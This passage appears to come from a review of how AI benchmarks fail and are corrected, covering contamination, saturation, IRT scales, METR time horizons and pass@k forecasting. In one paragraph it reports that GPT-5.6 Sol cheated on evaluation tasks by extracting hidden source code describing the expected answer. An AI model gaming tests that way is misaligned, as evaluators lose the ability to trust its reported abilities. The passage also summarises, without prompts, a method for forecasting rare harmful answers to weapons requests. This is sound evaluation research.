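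Some of the broken tasks make the benchmark easier because their weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The remaining faults, which tend to make correct work fail, affect 23% to 25% of the tasks. A model that fixed every described problem correctly but never guessed an unstated requirement would therefore score about 75% to 77%, which the best model had already exceeded.

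### When the answers are in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain a benchmark's questions or answers. A model that remembers an answer can pass without being able to work it out. In a comparison of success rates before and after training, memorization can look exactly like a new ability, because the model goes from never solving a problem to solving it every time.

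How much memorisation raises a model's score depends on which answers it has memorised. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a benchmark unaided and has memorised a random 10% of the answers. It could already solve about 70% of those problems, so its score rises by only three points. If the memorised answers all belong to problems it can't solve, the score rises by ten. Memorisation especially helps on faulty tasks, which a model can't solve by skill alone.

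OpenAI first noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 model passed 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

The company then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the original fix, so a separate judging model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions in detail. The Google model recalled the exact change for a task, and the lines where it belonged, from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI published examples of this recall but no count of the tasks affected, so the results show that contamination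 was present but not how much it raised the scores.

Anthropic tried to measure how much memorisation affected Claude Mythos Preview's scores. Another Claude model compared each submitted fix with the original and estimated the probability that the tested model had copied it from memory. Anthropic removed a problem if any attempt by any tested model looked memorised. At its main setting, this excluded 8% to 15% of the problems from each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead had been 13.1 points, so most of it remained.

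This is good evidence that copying doesn't explain most of the improvement, but weaker evidence about other uses of memory. The checking model had instructions to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce under the same constraints, so a model that remembers a required name and then writes the rest of the fix itself might not look suspicious. Anthropic also found signs that the new model had memorised some of the harder problems. Its score stayed steady when the suspect problems were put back, while the older models' scores fell.

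Rewriting the questions is a more direct test of whether models have memorised the answers. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about reading scientific charts, in its training data. It altered 100 of the items so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Three leading models did better on the altered items than on the originals, which suggests that memorised answers had not helped much. Anthropic could not easily do the same for MMMU-Pro, a set of illustrated exam questions, and left that benchmark out of its results.

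The association between performance and similarity to training data is stronger on older programming benchmarks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP. Models did far better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may be harmless, since common types of problem appear more often in training data and may also be easier. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of how the benchmark was checked, what was removed and how leaks were looked for.

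Wrong answer keys can also help detect contamination. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, it has either seen the key or made the same mistake as the person who wrote it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* suggests a check of this kind that looks at how models that score other models' responses behave when labels are unreliable.

### A survey of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how common saturation is. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, it calls this stagnation.

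Their saturation index is

exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models, divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. For two scores s₁ and s₅, written as proportions, the standard error is

√[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m],

where m would normally be the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root instead, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they wanted to keep the largest from dominating the results.

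Suppose the first model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on 400 questions. With the reduced size of 20, the standard error is 7.5 points, R is 0.27 and the index is 0.93, which falls in their highest category. With all 400 questions, the standard error is 1.7 points, R is 1.19 and the index is 0.24, which they would call low.

| Questions | First model | Fifth model | Index with reduced size | Index with full size |
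|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 95% | 93% | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 12% | 10% | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 93% | 0.70 | practically 0 |

The second row shows that the index alone can't detect a ceiling, because it measures only how close together the scores are. Scores of 12% and 10% give an even higher value than 95% and 93%, although the models fail most of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, and acknowledge that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart.

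The third row shows a drawback of using the reduced size. On 10,000 questions, a two-point gap is six ordinary standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance, yet the index still reaches 0.70, the threshold for high saturation. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although comparing the models question by question can distinguish them more precisely.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. This count depends heavily on the formula. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five. The order is therefore more reliable than the count.

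Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the strongest factors when the researchers considered all the properties together. Developers have had longer to work towards an older benchmark, and its questions have had longer to spread across the internet. After allowing for age, the researchers found no clear link between saturation and how often other papers cited a benchmark.

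Larger tests had lower saturation. This follows partly from the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. In the table, going from 400 to 10,000 questions lowers the index from 0.93 to 0.70 with no change in the scores. In practice, though, a larger test can still separate models that a smaller one can't.

Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those that keep their questions secret. They reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, and warn developers not to rely on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study would be unlikely to detect even a large protective effect. If two of those four were highly saturated, for example, the true share among private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. A private test can also reach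 its ceiling because models have learned the subject.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. The 40 benchmarks with known quality problems were more saturated than the 20 without, but they were also 21 months older on average, so the survey doesn't show whether the quality problems contributed to the saturation.

### Why scores stop rising

Scores on a benchmark may plateau because models have mastered it, the test is faulty, it has too few questions, or models are stuck for now. More than one cause can apply to the same benchmark, and the scores alone rarely show which.

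GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, probably has too few questions to separate the best models. In results Anthropic published in April 2026, four leading models scored between 91.3% and 94.5%. The highest and lowest scores differed by about six questions, or 1.2 standard errors by the ordinary formula. One of these models could be noticeably better at science than another without scoring clearly higher. Some of the questions the models still miss could also be faulty, which would put the models closer to the real ceiling than their scores suggest.

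A faulty test can make a model look less capable than it is. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of a very difficult expert-written exam called Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.28% and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.03%. After the expert review described in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, their scores rose to 78.66% and 75.65%. The corrected percentages are consistent with a set of 116 questions, which is too few to show that GPT-5.6 Sol's three-point lead is real.

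GPT-5.6 Sol solved 91.38% of the questions at least once in four attempts. So more than half of the failures remaining in its corrected score, 12.7 of 21.3 points, were on questions it solved in some attempts but not all.

When models really are stuck, the top scores are low and close together, as in the example of 12% and 10%. Such a benchmark may become useful again when developers find a better training method or give models new tools, but it may not stay useful for long. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six proof problems, Anthropic measured 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 97.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a score that leaves little room for later models to improve.

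To show that a model has mastered a benchmark, evaluators have to examine the failures that remain. On UGPhysics, one of the three public physics benchmarks in the expert review, only one of the 22 failures was the model's own mistake, so there was almost nothing left to improve on those questions. This result doesn't extend to physics as a whole, since both models still missed more than a fifth of the corrected questions on HLE-Physics.

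## Comparing models after a benchmark is saturated

One way to compare models that score near the top of a benchmark is to place them on an ability scale with no upper limit.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. From a record of who got which questions right, it estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question, or item. The two-parameter version extends the logistic curve from the previous section by letting its steepness differ between items. The chance that a model gets an item right is

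1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

Suppose a test has 80 easy items with a difficulty of −2 and 20 hard ones with a difficulty of 2.5, all with a discrimination of 1.5. Model E has an ability of 2 and model F an ability of 3.

| | Model E | Model F |
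|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each easy item | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Expected number right, of 80 easy items | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| Success rate on each hard item | 32.1% | 67.9% |
| Expected number right, of 20 hard items | 6.4 | 13.6 |

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the models' abilities from their answers. If both models get all 80 easy items right, and E gets 6 hard ones right and F gets 14, the abilities that make these results most likely are about 2.0 for E and 3.1 for F, each with a standard error of about 0.3. Nearly all the information about ability comes from the hard items. For model F, a single hard item provides about five times as much as the 80 easy ones together.

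The comparison also depends on the items' discrimination. If the 20 hard items had a discrimination of 0.5, E would average 8.8 correct answers and F 11.2, a difference too small to separate the two reliably with so few items.

IRT can't reliably estimate a model's ability when the model solves every item. Without the 20 hard items, both models would have a perfect score. A perfect score becomes more likely as the assumed ability rises, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. The score does set a lower limit, because a model with an ability below about 0.2 would get all 80 remaining items right less than 5% of the time, but it sets no upper limit. A Bayesian method would give a finite estimate, but that estimate would depend mostly on what the evaluator assumed before the test.

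### The Epoch Capabilities Index

When one benchmark has no hard items left, another may still have some. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method treats each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty and discrimination, and uses the model's score on the benchmark in place of the chance of a right answer.

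Scores from models tested on more than one benchmark put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a discrimination of 1. On the older one, model X scores 73% and model Y scores 95%, so X is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and Y is 3 units above it. Y scores 27% on the newer benchmark. This puts Y 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the newer benchmark must be 4 units harder than the older one. Model Z scores 73% on the newer benchmark, so it is 5 units above the older benchmark's difficulty and 4 units above X, although X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark.

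Here the whole link depends on Y. If some of Y's answers to the newer benchmark were cut off and it should have scored 50%, Z would end up a full unit too high. The real index has many more links, but new benchmarks tend to have few results. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar scale to study AI prices, deals with this by first fitting ten "anchor" benchmarks that connect older and newer models. It doesn't use saturated benchmarks as anchors.

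The fit determines only relative positions, so the scale needs a fixed starting point and unit. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI's abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Its lead over GPT-5 is therefore four fifths as large as GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162.

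The index is based on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability. Lee's separate indices for mathematics and software show where this assumption fails. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software it scored 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. When two models have close overall scores, their order therefore depends on how many mathematics and software benchmarks the index contains.

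The choice of benchmarks matters less when models are far apart in ability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from many agent benchmarks, fitted a simpler form of IRT to individual attempts and ranked models in an order that agreed with Epoch's. But these comparisons include models of very different ability, which almost any sensible test would rank correctly. A correlation of 0.95 still leaves a typical disagreement of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is too large to settle a two-point lead. At the pace the first study measured, that disagreement equals roughly three months of progress by the leading models.

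Faulty questions can also distort the scale. If no model can pass 5% of a benchmark's questions, a model 5 units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 94.4%. A fit that assumes a perfect score is possible would place that model only 2.8 units above that difficulty.

The units also have no meaning outside the index, so we can't tell from a score of 166 what work a model can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as the trade-off for combining so many benchmarks, and contrasts it with METR's approach, which ties ability to a quantity people can interpret. Reading tests have done something similar with the Lexile scale.

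### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

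Each agent then makes six attempts at every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The fitted success rate on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the agent instead of the task.

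The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which equals h divided by 4^(1/β). GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR's report on the model, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8, which together with h determines the rest of the curve.

| Success rate on GPT-5's curve | Length of task for a person |
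|---|---|
| 99% | about 30 seconds |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 26% | 8 hours |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is fitted only to the average success at each task length, so it can grow because the agent solves new tasks or because it more consistently solves those with mixed results. Only repeated runs of each task can show which happened.

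### How METR ran short of hard tasks

The method needs tasks that the best models fail. People could complete most of the original tasks in eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, enlarging the set from 170 to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

This was soon too few. When METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the 95% confidence interval for its 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a quote published by Understanding AI. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, ten some of the time, and five never. Most of the evidence for an upper limit had to come from the 15 it didn't solve reliably.

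With so few long tasks, choices in the analysis also matter more. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). According to the same note, errors in the human times can also make the best models' horizons look too long. Correcting for them might shorten those horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

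In May 2026, just over three months after enlarging the set, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts (METR, 2026).

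METR published a new version of its time horizon measure on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

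Using longer tasks doesn't remove the uncertainty about how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a true horizon of 40 hours could be measured as 17 or 92.

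The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when their work is assessed more broadly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons estimated from models' ECI scores with figures from inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Converting between scales may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat a one-week horizon as a week of ordinary office work.

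### Judging how models solve easy problems

Models that all solve a problem may still solve it differently. In October 2026, researchers from the LASR Labs fellowship programme and partners including the UK AI Security Institute tested whether those differences reveal ability. Their study, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, used transcripts, which are the full records of a model's reasoning, messages and use of tools.

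The researchers simulated saturation with past results. They grouped models by half-year of release and called an item saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They then used IRT to measure each new model's ability on the remaining, harder items. The prediction methods used only correct solutions to a sample of up to 100 saturated items. The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

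The best method was pairwise judging. A language model read two correct solutions to the same problem and judged which came from the more capable model. It compared each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever solution comes first. Comparisons between older models of known ability were used to work out how these choices correspond to differences in ability. Each new model was then compared with the older ones to place it on the same scale.

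| Mean squared error | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ability of the older models | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The new models all have a perfect score on the saturated items, so the baseline in the first row gives each of them the average ability of the previous half-year's models. Pairwise judging cut the squared error by a factor of 5.3, which reduced the typical error from 1.17 units of ability to 0.51. An error of half a unit is still sizeable, since on an item with a discrimination of 1 it is the difference between a 50% and a 62% chance of success. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. Scoring solutions one at a time, or using features such as their length, did not do significantly better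 than the baseline overall.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because it doesn't account for new models usually being better. In coding, the study's overall ability estimates average −0.9 for early 2025, 0.3 for late 2025 and 1.3 for early 2026. Assuming that the first rise would repeat would have given a prediction of 1.5 for every model from early 2026, with a mean squared error of about 0.14. Pairwise judging had the same error across both periods.

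The late-2025 models provide better evidence for the method. Their coding abilities ranged from −0.9 to 1.1, so giving them all the same prediction would leave an error of at least 0.6. Pairwise judging had an average error of 0.14 over both periods, so its error on this group was at most 0.28. These comparisons are rough because the study scored its predictions against ability on the harder items alone, but they suggest that the judge found real differences between models.

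Much of the evidence was in the models' reasoning. In a version of the test with fewer items, hiding this reasoning raised the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62. Companies often keep their models' reasoning private, but even with all of it hidden, the method beat the baseline in coding on each of six closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

The method failed on the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and write out long chains of thought before they answer. In mathematics, its mean squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models from that period and 6.20 for five reasoning models. It placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, missing the largest jump in ability in the data. Removing their reasoning from the transcripts lowered the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar length of the text didn't fully explain the failure. The judge had learned what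 better solutions looked like from models trained in a different way.

### Writing harder tests

Harder problems give the most direct evidence, but models soon score well on those too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (the hardest level of a set of advanced mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (a set of games whose rules the player has to work out) and 100% on ExploitBench (a hacking test). The best score on SWE-Bench Pro passed 80% within eight months. Just over three months after enlarging its task set, METR warned about the longest measurements made with it.

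LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add new questions, and the AIME contest supplies a new set of problems every year. New questions reduce contamination, but they restore the differences between models' scores only if they are also harder.

Long tasks take a lot of work to write and time. If three people each attempt 50 tasks that take a week, the timing alone takes 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. By the time the results are ready, developers may have released better models. Judging transcripts from existing benchmarks takes much less work and can give an early estimate while a new test is in preparation. It can't replace the new test, because the judge needs reference models whose ability on harder problems is already known. If researchers also run older models on the new test, they can use IRT to place its results on the same scale as earlier ones.

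The newest tests are harder to saturate because they include work that software can't grade. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

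## Forecasting from repeated attempts and from rising scores

Forecasters use benchmark results to predict how a model would do with many more attempts, how well it will score after more training, and what later models will achieve. The first forecast depends on the few problems the model almost never solves, the second on the rare successes that training can build on, and the third on the benchmark's true ceiling. Benchmark results give little information about any of these.

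### From a few dozen attempts to a thousand

Measuring pass@1,000 directly takes at least 1,000 attempts per problem. The shortcut that takes the least compute is to measure pass@k at small k, plot its logarithm against the logarithm of k, and extend the straight line. But the line can rise above 100%. If pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 30%, it predicts 90% at k = 100 and 270% at k = 1,000. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* tested this method on real data and found that it often predicted rates above 100%.

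A better approach is to estimate how success rates vary across the benchmark's problems and calculate pass@k from that. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by sorting the observed rates into bins and fitting a curve to them. On artificial data, their method estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit. But in the later tests, it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

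*Efficient Prediction* assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The method picks the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely. The predicted share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then

B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. At large k this share shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), so α largely decides the forecast. The method also saves attempts by always choosing a problem with the fewest successes so far.

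The researchers checked their forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and jailbreaking. Using far fewer attempts, their method came closest to the true curve up to k = 1,000, and for some models its squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. In an artificial test with 64 problems and 256 attempts in total, its typical error at k = 1,000 was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for the binning method. That test was easy because the true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is itself a beta distribution.

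### Why the hardest problems decide the forecast

How fast pass@k grows at large k depends on the problems with the lowest success rates, and a small sample can't distinguish those rates. A model that solves a problem in 1 of 1,000 attempts on average has a 98.4% chance of failing all of its first 16 attempts. If its success rate is 1 in 10,000, that chance is 99.8%. Over 1,000 attempts, the model has a 63% chance of solving the first problem at least once, but only a 10% chance of solving the second.

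Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem generally can't determine pass@k for any k above n, however many problems the benchmark has. A small version of their argument compares two benchmarks. The model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the first, while on the second they are 21.1% for half the problems and 78.9% for the other half. With three attempts per problem, both benchmarks have the same expected result, in which a quarter of the problems have no successes, a quarter have one, a quarter have two and a quarter have three. But after 20 attempts, 4.8% of the first benchmark's problems remain unsolved, compared with 0.4% of the second's.

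Singh and Singh applied this to the 10,000-attempt records that Brown and colleagues published. They calculated every value of the unsolved share at k = 1,000 compatible with the results of 16 or 64 attempts.

| Llama 3 model and benchmark | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range compatible with 16 attempts | Range compatible with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, competition mathematics | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
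| 70B, competition mathematics | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| 70B, school word problems | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| 70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

The ranges assume that the evaluator knows the exact distribution of success counts, which would take an unlimited number of similar problems. With 100 to 150 real problems, the uncertainty is much larger, so 64 attempts may not be enough, even though the last column suggests they are.

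The beta distribution narrows the range by assuming a shape, and the assumption can be wrong. Singh and Singh fitted it to the distribution of success counts expected from 64 attempts. It put the unsolved share at 8.7% for the smaller model in competition mathematics, where their best estimate was 6.6%, and at 4.3% for the larger one, where it was 3.0%. On CodeContests the fit gave 72.3% against 68.1%. (These estimates allow for some success on problems that the model never solved in 10,000 attempts, so they differ slightly from the table.)

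On the school word problems, the fit predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved, about 1/200 of the actual share. Of the 127 problems, 126 had success rates above 20%. The other had a rate of 13 in 10,000 and accounted for the whole unsolved share. A smooth curve fitted to 126 easy problems predicts almost no very hard ones. The fit's forecast of pass@1,000 was off by only 0.2 percentage points, but it was badly wrong about whether any problem would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

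*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that a plain beta distribution also excludes problems that the model never solves, and that such problems would keep coverage below 100%.

### Rare behaviour across many queries

A related forecast is for a model that answers millions of different queries once each. This forecast depends on the upper end of the distribution instead of the lower end, because the queries most likely to produce a harmful answer matter most.

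*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this developed at Anthropic. For each test query, the researchers measure the probability that the model produces the harmful behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They then transform the ten highest probabilities and fit a line relating them to how rare such queries are. In effect, they assume that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in a million. The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Two more such drops take it to 4.5 and then about 3.4, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a probability of about 1 in 2,400.

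The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000.

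If the 1.7 and the 72% describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method is usually close but occasionally far off. It underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but unlike real misuse. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of working. Every test relied on the assumption that future queries resemble the test queries, which would be false if attackers learned from their failed attempts.

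### From pass@k today to pass@1 after training

RLVR reinforces successful attempts, so a model that sometimes solves a problem can learn from those successes. This suggests using pass@k before training to predict pass@1 afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) tested this on models after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. Ordinary accuracy at that stage was often a misleading guide to accuracy after reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k and the model's error in predicting unseen worked solutions were better predictors. Using them raised the share of variation explained by up to 0.5, to double what ordinary accuracy achieved.

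In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning to the copies. Copies with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards. This is a fairly weak test of the relationship, since later copies had seen more text and were probably better at everything. But reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early, raising pass@1 on school word problems from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training.

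Some runs from these early copies did not improve, and the published scores leave them out. A forecaster who relies on those scores would overestimate the chance that a given run succeeds.

The starting point also determined whether pass@32 rose or fell. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on written solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, the second stage raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. When they applied reinforcement learning to the same copy without the fine-tuning, both scores rose. They argue that narrowing is a side effect of the earlier fine-tuning, because the model has already been trained on solutions to the same questions and has less left to discover.

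But the two routes often led to similar final scores. From 10 billion tokens onwards, the directly trained model's pass@32 about matched that of the model that had gone through both stages. On the two-stage route, fine-tuning had already produced most of the gain in pass@32, so the score before reinforcement learning was much higher than on the direct route. The finding shows that forecasters need to state which checkpoint they are starting from. It is weaker evidence that direct reinforcement learning leaves a model able to solve more problems. The test also stopped at 32 attempts, while many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found occurred at more than 32.

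### When pass@k is zero

The prediction is most likely to fail when the starting score is zero. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, so applying them in turn to 12345 gives 23451, then 53451. Each model could do either operation almost perfectly. The test problems required chains of two to four operations that included both. Some versions of each model were also given 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed chains before reinforcement learning.

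| Model | Worked examples of mixed chains | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7.3% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 53.3% | 86.8% |

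Among the six versions that started above zero, pass@64 before training exactly predicted their order after training. But it was not an upper limit, since all six ended with a pass@1 above their earlier pass@64. This happened because what they learned on some problems carried over to others.

Gemma without worked examples is the exception. It solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet after training it reached an average pass@1 of 47.6% over three runs. Qu found in the training records that, before training, Gemma could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were apparently enough for training to work. If the test problems were equally hard, a sample of 150 would contain no solvable problem 64% of the time, so a score of zero was unsurprising even for a model that training could improve.

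*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) proposes a better predictor for such cases: the number of groups of attempts expected to contain a success during training. If the success rate is 1 in 1,000 and each group has eight attempts, about eight of 1,000 groups should contain a success. With 100 groups, the expected number is 0.8, and there is a 45% chance that none contains a success. In the paper's artificial world, training discovered a new action when the expected number was well above a threshold and only made existing behavior more consistent when it was well below. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, so a single run could mislead in either direction. The fitted rule predicted the outcome for training settings between those already tested, but not for lower learning rates or new model sizes.

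*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that in the worst case, any method that learns only from right-or-wrong marks may need exponentially many of them to improve significantly on the base model.

### How much of the gap training can close

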